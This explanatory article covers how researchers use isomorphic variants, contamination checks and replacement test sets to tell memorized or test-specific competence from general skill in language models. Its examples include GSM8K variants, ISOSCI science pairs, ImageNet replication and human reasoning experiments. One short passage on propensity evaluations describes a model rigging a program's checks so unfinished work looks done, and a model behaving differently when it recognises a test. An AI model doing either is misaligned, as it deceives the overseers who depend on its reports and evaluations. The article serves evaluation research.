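# Using isomorphic task variants to tell test-specific from general competence in AI models

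## What a test score shows and what it leaves open

An isomorphic variant of a test question takes the same steps to solve as the original but has different wording, numbers, names or subject matter. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can score well on a published test because they have the skill the test's authors wanted to measure, or because they learned from text that contained the questions or many others like them. The score looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore check whether a model still answers correctly on isomorphic variants, since the changes should make no difference to someone with the skill.

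Much of this work began with grade-school arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K, a public benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule). In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18 a day. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) keeps the story but changes the numbers to 20 eggs laid, five eaten, six used for baking and a price of $3, so the answer becomes $27. The published problem is the base item, and the rewritten one is its variant. If a model answers the base item correctly but gets the variant wrong, the type of arithmetic can't explain the difference, because both versions need two subtractions and a multiplication.

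Failures of this kind happen, though at least one recent model rarely fails this way on problems this easy. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 50 altered versions of each. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems drawn from that collection. Reasoning step by step in words, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. The difference, 1.3 percentage points, is the variant gap. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in 5.

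### Why a model might pass one version and fail the other

The model may have memorized the problem, which means that it answers by recalling a specific item it has seen before and stops succeeding when that item changes. Its wrong answers sometimes show signs of this recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that when exactly one number in a problem is changed, a model relying on memory may still give the old answer, while a model that works the problem out should reach a new one. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity, and in one of them the correct answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly computed −1, objected that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then got back to 20 through the false equation 100 − |−1| = 20. The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to see where the 20 came from if not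 from the original problem.

A model can also do well without remembering any particular item, by learning how problems of this type usually go. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) deleted the final sentence of GSM8K problems, the one that asks the question. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and Sun and colleagues suggest memory or pattern matching as the reason. The evidence for this is weakened by the fact that the missing question can be guessed from the remaining text, such as a statement that Janet sells her remaining eggs for $2 each. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) also point out in *VAR-MATH* that many contest problems have simple answers such as 0 or 1, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.

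Or the new numbers may be harder. Another of the duck variants has 1,600 eggs, 400 of them for baking, and the answer is now $2,394. The steps are the same but there is more room for a slip. Li and colleagues also record an actual pass followed by a fail, by a math-trained model called Abel. Two people cook a meal in 98 minutes, and Betsy's part takes 18 minutes longer than Donovan's; Abel correctly gave Betsy 58 minutes. In the variant the meal takes 9.8 hours and Betsy's part takes "1.8 times longer". Abel set up the right equation, found 3.5 hours for Donovan, and then put 1.8 × 3.5 at 6 instead of 6.3. Nothing about that mistake points to memorization. (The edit also turned a difference into a ratio, so it changed more than the numbers.)

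Some such failures involve more than slips of arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) sorted the wrong answers that five older models gave after one type of number change and found errors in the solution steps, such as a missing step, in 93.2% of them. Careful designers also keep the arithmetic easy. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K. Yao and colleagues rewrote a contest problem in which two cyclists 45 miles apart ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. In their version the speeds vary but always add up to 30, so the cyclists still meet after an hour and a half.

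A model sometimes fails because of how the question is worded or how the tester asks for the answer. In one of Kutakh's problems, a man buys cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the cannolis he just bought or to all those he now has. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the original almost every time. On the altered versions, it failed 9 times out of 11 when Kutakh had it write code to find the answer, but only twice when it reasoned in words. A tester who had tried only the code-writing method might have concluded that the model could not do the problem.

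The remaining possible explanation is chance. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and even a model set to always choose the likeliest word, as Kutakh's was, will fail on some numbers and not on others. In five pairs the model solved only the altered version, which recall of the original cannot explain. But if chance were the only cause, the reverse should be about equally common, and the model solved only the original in 18 pairs.

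Statisticians have two standard ways to express how much chance could matter. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of a study, would contain the true value 95% of the time; for Kutakh's gap of 1.3 points it runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.2. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large, by convention less than 5% of the time, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 18 to 5 about once in a hundred tries. Both calculations treat the 1,000 pairs as independent. They came from at most 100 base items, so the true uncertainty is larger. (Kutakh reports a p-value of .096, but that figure compares three ways of prompting the model, not original and altered problems.)

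The way researchers select questions can make chance look like a finding. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes an early check of this type, in which researchers altered the numbers or framing of 20 questions and compared 64 solutions to each question before and after the change. They had picked questions that the model already answered correctly, so some decline was likely whatever the cause. They did not interpret the effect they saw as obvious evidence of memorization.

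### How models learn, and how test questions get into the training data

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct predictions more likely. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages can reinforce a memorized answer as well as a method for finding it. If the duck problem and its solution appear in the pretraining text, for example, remembering "18" lowers the prediction error just as well as learning to subtract.

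Testing comes after training, when the parameters no longer change. The tester sends the model a question, often preceded by a few solved examples, and a program compares the final answer with the answer key. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that benchmark scores help people measure progress, write regulation and decide whether to deploy a model. They studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half no longer reliably separated the best models from one another.

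However, people are rarely interested in the score itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct, a social science term for a quantity that researchers must infer from scores because they cannot measure it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as the extent to which a test measures what its designers intend it to measure. Construct validity is threatened by contamination, which is the presence of test items or their solutions in the training data or within the model's reach during the test, as when a model with web access looks up the question and finds the published answer.

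The simplest way for test questions to get into a model's training data is for developers to copy them from public benchmarks when collecting text from the web. Developers try to filter the questions out, usually by searching for matching strings of text, but these filters miss a lot. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after the exact questions are gone: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic data (training text written by other models).

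Most companies keep their training data private, so it is usually impossible to check how much of this a model has seen, but Olmo 3 is an exception. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found exact copies of about half the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, which Olmo's developers have since removed. They also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose essentially the same task in different words. Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, and no filter removed even 1% of those for MBPP.

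*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training items as contamination if they are exact copies of test items, have the same meaning, or merely come from the same source, such as the other half of the same benchmark. By that standard, training a model on the 7,473 GSM8K problems intended for that purpose contaminates its results on the 1,319 test problems. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to explain why this matters. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something closer to muscle memory.

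### Test-specific and general competence

A model has test-specific competence when its success depends on features of one test, such as its items, format or conventions, and does not carry over to other tasks that need the same skill. It has general competence when its success carries over to any task that needs the skill, including tasks that look nothing like the test.

No person or machine has fully general competence. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head will probably fail with seven-digit numbers, but nobody would conclude from this that they had memorized the two-digit answers. Test-specific and general competence therefore differ by degree, and it is useful to ask how much a task can change before the person or model starts to fail.

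Spiesberger and colleagues measured this distance by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, and then testing it on the other half, for which it had received no duplicates. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The gain was more than memorization, because these were different questions. Yet the model's score on a separate set of detective puzzles hardly moved. They call this pattern shallow generalization. The evidence that the generalization was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred, because the model scored close to random guessing on the detective puzzles before and after training, and a test that hard might not show a modest improvement. When they repeated the experiment with MBPP, a programming benchmark, the gains carried over to another programming benchmark, HumanEval, where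 accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task can also fail completely at a close variant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then a leading model, correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32 about a third of the time. This is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and worked examples are all over the web. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 was never right. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows how test-specific success can mislead. A tester who tried only the temperature formula would have credited the model with some general ability to apply linear functions.

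### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The examples so far, such as the duck problem, are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it tries. Asking a model to find a security flaw in software is another. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A tester might give a model a programming task that it cannot complete honestly, and record whether it admits this or rigs the program's checks so that the work appears finished.

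In a capability evaluation, one clear success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, provided recall and luck have been ruled out. A failure may only mean that the tester prompted the model poorly or that the model did not try. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something, so a model that rigs the checks in 2% of attempts differs from one that rigs them in half of them, although both are able to. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

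### Changing what should not matter

The basic method is to hold the skill fixed, change the rest of the task, and compare accuracy on the original items with accuracy on the variants. Some researchers write new questions in the style of an old benchmark. Others turn a question into a template, with slots for names and numbers and a rule that computes the answer for each filling. A counterfactual variant replaces the usual rules of a task with stated, unusual ones, such as arithmetic in base 9. Researchers can also move a problem into unfamiliar subject matter, reword it, or change only its layout, for example by reordering the answer options. The most distant comparison is between scores on separate benchmarks that are supposed to require the same skill. In propensity evaluations, researchers instead hold fixed the choice the model faces and what is at stake in it. With any of these methods,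 they need reason to believe that the variant still tests the same thing and is no harder than the original.

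## When two tasks test the same skill

Suppose a model solves 90% of a benchmark's questions and 80% of their variants. A gap like this is evidence of test-specific competence only if four conditions hold: the variants require the same skill as the original questions, they are equally hard for someone who has that skill, the model has not seen them before, and the gap is larger than chance would produce.

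The variant may need a skill that the base item does not. If someone rewrites the duck problem with the egg price in euros and asks for the earnings in dollars, a model can fail because it mishandles the exchange rate. That failure would be little evidence of whether it can subtract and multiply.

A variant that tests the same skill may still be harder, as when an arithmetic problem changes 16 eggs to 1,600. A tester can estimate the effect by giving both versions to solvers who have seen neither. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower on the variants. If the comparison group also scores 10 points lower, the added difficulty is enough to explain the model's drop. If the group scores only 3 points lower, 7 points of the model's drop remain unexplained. This subtraction assumes that the change adds about the same difficulty for the group as for the model, which is doubtful when the group is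 human.

The opposite error occurs if the model has seen the variant. The model can then recall both answers, so the gap shrinks or disappears even though its success is just as test-specific. Any set of variants that stays public for long carries this risk, especially since the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried on reworded programming exercises removed almost none of them.

And if the gap is within the range of chance, nothing follows from it. On a 20-question test, 10 points is two questions.

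Even when all four premises hold, they show only that some of the model's success depended on something the tester changed. The model may have relied on the exact wording, the old numbers or a habit of treating duck problems in a certain way.

### What a gap of zero shows

A strong model can have memorized much of a test and still show almost no gap. Suppose it recalls the answers to a share *m* of the base items, tries to work out everything else, and succeeds on a share *s* of those attempts. It then solves *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* of the base items and *s* of the variants, so the gap is *m*(1 − *s*). If it has memorized half the test, the gap is 25 points when it can work out half of the problems and 2 points when it can work out 96%.

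Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 96.6% of the altered arithmetic problems in Kutakh's experiment, 1.3 points lower than its score on the originals. If recall alone caused the gap, and the recalled problems were no easier than the rest, the gap would be consistent with the model having memorized 38% of the originals. That memorization would hardly affect the score, because the model could solve nearly all of those problems anyway. The gap measures how much of the score depends on memory, so it can be small even when a model has memorized many problems.

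A gap of zero therefore shows that the model's score stayed the same after one type of change, on problems of one level of difficulty. It doesn't show that the model had never seen the test. Two errors could also have canceled, for example if the variants were slightly easier and the model had memorized some base items. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses on both versions will also have a gap of about zero.

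### From new wording to a new test

How much a tester can learn from a gap, whatever its size, depends on what they left unchanged. The table lists the main kinds of variant from closest to most distant.

| Kind of variant | What stays the same | What a model can still rely on | Why a skilled model might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Story, numbers, answer | A remembered answer | Ambiguous phrasing |
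| New values | Story, steps | A remembered method for this story | Harder arithmetic |
| New subject matter | Steps | Practice with this type of problem | Missing facts about the new subject |
| Changed rules | General method | Practice with other unusual rules | Habit, or an extra rule to keep in mind |
| New test of the same ability | The ability, as the designers describe it | Habits that suit tests in general | Almost any difference between the tests |

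Rewording a problem is the weakest check, because the answer to the duck problem is still "18". Nwadike and colleagues distinguish recall of an exact text, which usually survives only small changes in wording, from learned associations, which also survive a paraphrase. One of their examples asks where Sammy might go to find people. A model that has learned which words go together can easily choose "populated areas", and rewording the question would not remove that association.

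Variants that change the rules are much harder. In base 9, 15 + 26 is 42, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that has only learned common sums will output 41. But a model that has learned how to carry may also output 41 by defaulting to base 10, as a person might.

Success on a distant variant is better evidence of general competence than success on a close one, because the distant variant shares fewer features with the original that the model could rely on. But failure on a distant variant is weaker evidence of test-specific competence, because the tester has less reason to think that the two tasks need the same skill and are equally hard.

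### Puzzles with the same structure and different difficulty

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. Much of their work used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time to reach a target arrangement, taking only the top disk from a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

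*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes two disguised versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, each with three monsters and three globes. In the Monster Move problem, the monsters pass globes to each other. A monster holding two globes may pass on only the larger, and it may not pass a globe to a monster that holds a larger one. In the Monster Change problem, the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes under corresponding rules. Both puzzles have the same set of positions and moves as the Tower of Hanoi, so the shortest solution is the same length in all three.

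In early experiments by John Hayes and Herbert Simon, people nevertheless took about twice as long to solve the Change problems as the Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

Their explanation was working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in the Move problem, people sometimes had to compare globes held by two different monsters, which meant remembering one while looking at the other. In the Change problem, they also had to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. People judged single moves more slowly when they had to picture more objects.

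But these differences were too small to account for the total solution times, and the rest came from planning. People began with a long exploratory phase, moving slowly and getting no closer to the goal, because remembering and applying the rules left too little memory to plan even two moves ahead. With practice, the rules took up less memory, and people then went almost straight to the solution, at a similar speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick reproduced this pattern with a computer model whose working memory held about five items.

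The fast final phase suggests that people could solve any of the versions once they had learned the rules well. A tester who compared only the total times might instead have concluded that people had a special talent for disks and pegs.

In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave people 12 problems in each of three versions and standardized the presentation. The Monster Move version was still the hardest and the original the easiest. Practice on one version made people faster on the next, unless the next was the original, which was already so easy that earlier practice did not help. Only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions shared. The skill carried over even though the versions differed in difficulty, so a performance gap between two isomorphic tasks does not rule out general competence.

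The way people enter their moves can also affect how quickly they solve a problem. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who moved the pieces directly on a screen solved the Monster Change problem in half the time taken by those using pencil and paper.

These ratios do not apply to AI models, which do not share human limits on working memory and usually get a puzzle as text. The disk version might be as hard for a model as the monster version, or harder. But the experiments do show that tasks with identical structure can differ in difficulty, so researchers have to measure the difficulty of each version.

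### The four-card problem

Whether people solve a problem at all can also depend on its subject matter. In the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people pick D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7. In Wason's experiments, fewer than 10% found the right answer.

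In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the letters and numbers with a scene in a bar. They asked people to imagine being police officers checking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. The right choice is to check the beer drinker and the person who is under age, and the magazine Nautilus reports that 75% of people solved this version. If the bar problem were the base item and the letters-and-numbers problem its variant, people's scores would drop by more than 65 points from one to the other, even though they had memorized neither.

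Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and five now-old language models on newly written problems of this kind. The models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, a difference that was statistically significant for three models and borderline for the other two. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", believability had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people or models. Changing a problem's subject matter is therefore more likely to produce a gap in accuracy when the logic is hard, even if the model has seen neither version.

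Whether that gap counts as test-specific competence depends on how the tester defines the skill. If the skill is checking any if-then rule, someone who can check a rule about drinkers but not one about letters and numbers lacks general competence. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the arbitrary version, so by this definition many mathematicians lack it too. If the skill is enforcing familiar social rules, the version with letters and numbers is not a fair variant.

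Some versions of the task may ask a different question. *Use or misuse of the selection task?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) discusses an experiment by the psychologist Leda Cosmides in which a man called Big Kiku promises cassava root to anyone who gets a facial tattoo. Cosmides asked participants whether Big Kiku had cheated any of four men and which cards would show whether he had broken his word. In this version, 71% correctly chose the cards for the man with the tattoo and the man who got no root.

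Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that anyone who received root had to get a tattoo. Strictly, the cards to check were now those for the man who received root and the man without a tattoo. But 75% of people still picked the man with the tattoo and the man who got no root, the choice that would catch Big Kiku cheating. Cosmides saw this as evidence of an evolved ability to detect cheaters. Sperber and Girotto think people either took the rule to work in both directions or ignored it and answered the question about cheating. That question only requires people to pick out cards that might combine two features, payment made and goods not received. Sperber and Girotto found that people do this easily even when the category is artificial.

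A social rule doesn't always help, either. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept Reasoners or Pragmatic Virtuosos?*, note that most people solve the problem when the rule is about what someone must do and fail when it is only descriptive. Yet by changing which facts the text made seem relevant, they got more than 80% of people to fail with a "must" rule. In an earlier experiment, Sperber, Francesco Cara and Girotto got more than half to succeed with a descriptive one. Moving a problem into a new subject requires rewriting the text around it, and the new text may give away more or less of the answer than the original did.

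### Matched problems from different sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to create science problems that need the same reasoning and different knowledge. Their definition of an isomorphic pair has four parts:

- The two problems come from different sciences.
- They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and putting numbers into it, or following a chain of unit conversions.
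- Each fact needed for one problem corresponds to exactly one fact needed for the other, and swapping the facts turns one solution into the other.
- No fact is needed for both.

In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that occupies 49.2 liters at 300 kelvin. The solver has to recall the law PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, T is temperature and R is a constant, 0.0821 in these units. The pressure is 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 ÷ 49.2, or about 1.0 atmosphere.

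In the chemistry problem, the solver has to find the pH, a measure of acidity, of a weak acid. The acid's concentration C is 0.10 moles per liter, and its dissociation constant Kₐ, which measures how readily it releases hydrogen ions, is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver has to recall that pH = −log√(KₐC). Here KₐC is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its square root is about 0.00134, and the pH is 2.87.

Both problems require recalling a formula, substituting values and computing, but so do many school science exercises. The acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. The gas problem also requires two facts, the gas law and the value of R, whereas Abdaljalil and colleagues list only one for the acid problem. Their example therefore doesn't quite fit the third part of their definition.

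To make the pairs, the researchers collected 2,315 questions from three public benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, SciBench and the science part of MMLU. These had no earth science questions, so the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 96. Claude then wrote partner problems in other sciences for a sample of the questions, which produced 429 candidate pairs. Three AI judges (Claude again, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the logic matched, the knowledge was separate, the difficulty was equal and the problems were complete. A pair passed only if every judge gave it at least 3.5 on all four criteria. Of the 217 pairs that passed, the researchers kept 144 so that each combination of sciences had a similar number. Claude, which was judging problems it had written, never rejected a pair that the other two judges accepted, so its ratings did not change which pairs passed.

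Two human experts also rated 50 of the candidates and agreed with each other on 42. The AI judges had accepted 17 of those 42, and the experts rejected one of the 17. That is a good result for a small sample, but two of the example pairs that Abdaljalil and colleagues print have obvious faults.

In one problem, a liquid flows at 18 meters per second through a pipe 2 cm in diameter, and the solver must find its speed where the pipe widens to 3 cm. The area depends on the square of the diameter, so the answer is 18 × (2/3)², or 8 meters per second. A solver who forgets to square gets 12, which is one of the answer options. The partner problem, about gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so solvers can't make an equivalent mistake.

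The other pair asks for the probability that an average falls within a range, once for oxygen intake and once for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems require the same statistical theorem, so they don't test separate knowledge. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for both, but the correct value for the salt solution is about 0.878, so a model that solves that problem correctly gets no credit.

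### Whether 63 out of 69 is more than chance

Abdaljalil and colleagues used these pairs to study what models gain from a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out extended working before answering. They made five comparisons, all with models that are now old. In two, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other three, they compared a reasoning model with a standard one from the same developer, such as OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version failed.

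Across the five comparisons, 69 pairs had at least one gain, and in 63 of them (91.3%) the gain was on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues call these 63 gains knowledge-dependent. They argue that better reasoning should help with both problems, since both need the same steps, so a gain on one alone must come from better recall of facts.

But random gains would look much the same. Suppose each problem has a probability *p* of showing a gain, independently of its partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and at least one with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Among pairs with any gain, the share with only one is 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is 97% when *p* is 5%.

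The actual rate was close to this. There were 75 gains in 1,440 chances (288 problems in each of five comparisons), or 5.2%. At that rate, about two pairs should have gained on both problems by luck, but six did. If anything, gains coincided more often than expected by chance, though the 91% seems to imply the opposite. Six is a small number, however, and some pairs may have consisted of two hard problems, which gave the reasoning version room to gain on both.

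The share would be high even if a reasoning mode fixed every failure. GPT-4o-mini solved 61.5% of the problems, so a reasoning model that solved everything would gain on the other 38.5%. If GPT-4o-mini's failures were independent, then by the same formula, 76% of the pairs with a gain would have it on only one problem, because GPT-4o-mini had already solved the other. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe their percentage as an upper bound on how far gains depend on knowledge, since a real improvement in reasoning might show up only on the harder problem. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve facts.

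Many of the gains may have been due to chance, because each version of a model answered each problem only once. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had failed with reasoning off, but it also failed 20 that it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. This is what one would expect if reasoning made no overall difference and some answers changed from run to run. The modes also differed less than their names suggest, because the prompt told the models to think step by step in both.

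Invalid responses add to the noise. Across all the benchmarks, 23.1% of requests produced no valid answer, mostly because the model reached the length limit. On the paired problems, Qwen3-32B gave 88 invalid responses out of 288 with reasoning on and 86 with it off. An answer that is cut off in standard mode and complete in reasoning mode counts as a gain, even if the model could have solved the problem in both modes. When Abdaljalil and colleagues excluded invalid responses from their three main comparisons, the number of pairs with a gain fell from 43 to 36. The share of those pairs with a gain on only one problem barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.4%, but random gains would keep that share high with or without the invalid responses.

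A fairer test would run each problem many times in both modes and look only at pairs where the standard mode usually fails both problems. If reasoning helps with the shared steps, it should then raise accuracy on both. If accuracy rose on only one, the model might lack knowledge that the other requires, the problems might not be well matched, or an answer key might be wrong. The model might also have memorized the original problem, because most of the originals came from public benchmarks and their partners were new.

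## Memorized test items and newly written replacements

A model can remember a test item in more than one way. A model with exact recall can continue the item's original text, including the answer, but may fail if someone rewords the question. Another model may recognize the item in any wording. A model can also know the source without remembering the item. For example, many coding tests draw on Django, a public toolkit for building websites, and a model trained on years of Django code may know which file does what. This is real knowledge that an experienced Django programmer also has, but it won't help with an unfamiliar project, so a test built on Django can overstate how well the model would do there.

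### Changing the answer and keeping the answer

Two edits to a test question can together separate recall from problem solving. One changes a number so that the correct answer changes, and the other rewords the question without changing the answer.

| How the model answers | After an edit that changes the answer | After a rewording that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the exact text only | Old answer or a wrong guess | Probably fails |
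| Recalls the item in any wording | Old answer | Correct |
| Works the problem out | New answer | Correct |

Rewording alone cannot distinguish the last two rows, which is why the test needs both edits.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied both edits to grade-school problems, using three small DeepSeek models. It kept only problems that a model had solved within ten tries without writing out any reasoning, since the model might have remembered these. On English problems edited to have a different answer, the largest model still gave the old answer 32% of the time without written reasoning and 20% with it. On the reworded problems, it scored 81% without written reasoning and 99% with it.

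A model that remembered every problem would have given the old answer nearly every time. The 32% figure probably overstates recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged and the model had ten chances to guess the old number. The 81% also doesn't mean that the model knew the other 19% only by their exact wording, because some of those problems may have entered the experiment through a lucky guess.

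A competent solver can also fail a problem with an altered condition by mistaking the change for a misprint. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of familiar Chinese-language problems and found performance losses above 50%, which it attributes to recitation. Extra instructions and worked examples did not eliminate the losses, which makes the misprint explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

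### New photographs for an old test

Researchers can also replace the whole test with new items, written or collected by the same procedure as the originals. Unlike questions made from templates, the new items don't match the old ones one to one, so the two sets can at best be equally hard on average.

The best-known example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used in image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving their models against the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Like the original team, they paid online workers to select the pictures that showed the right object.

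Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to about 72%. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, but they could not rule out a form of overfitting that affected every model equally.

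They also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For each picture, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the most popular pictures, which had an average share of 93%. It was 12 points lower on a test designed to match the original pictures (an average share of 73%, against 71% for the originals), although both new tests were correctly labeled.

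The matched pictures were harder even though workers had selected them as often as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a bias in the matching. As few as ten workers had judged each picture, so the share who selected it depended partly on chance. When researchers choose from a pool with many unclear pictures, some of their picks will have scored well only by luck. After the team measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way.

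Testing people might not have revealed the problem. On CIFAR-10, a second image benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the new images that were hardest for models did not significantly affect human accuracy.

### A second set of arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K. The researchers commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people who were not allowed to use language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with about the same number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

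They checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to spot the one new problem in a set of five. They were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- Two models with training data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because one of them was GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1% of either.

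The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which solved 43.7% of the old problems and 35.7% of the new ones. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on the new ones. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6.3 points, solved half of GSM1k, so it had learned more than the answers to the old problems.

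The size of the gap for any single model is uncertain because it also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples before each question and the phrasing of the answers, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the gap for DeepSeekMath 7B RL went from −3.1 to 6.4. The average gap across a model family is steadier. For the six Phi models, it was 3.8 points with the first prompt and 2.3 with the second.

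GPT-4o may still have memorized part of GSM8K. Chance can easily shift a comparison of this size by 2 points, and by the formula given earlier, a true gap of 2.2 points would mean the model had memorized about 30% of the test.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memory. They measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test items, since models usually give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two orderings are identical. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.)

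The exceptions suggest that leaked questions are only part of the cause. Math-Shepherd, a math-trained version of Mistral, had a gap of 7.2 points but gave the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used another model to score its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught it GSM8K's solution methods without showing it the problems. Test-specific competence can also arise without memorized items when developers collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it.

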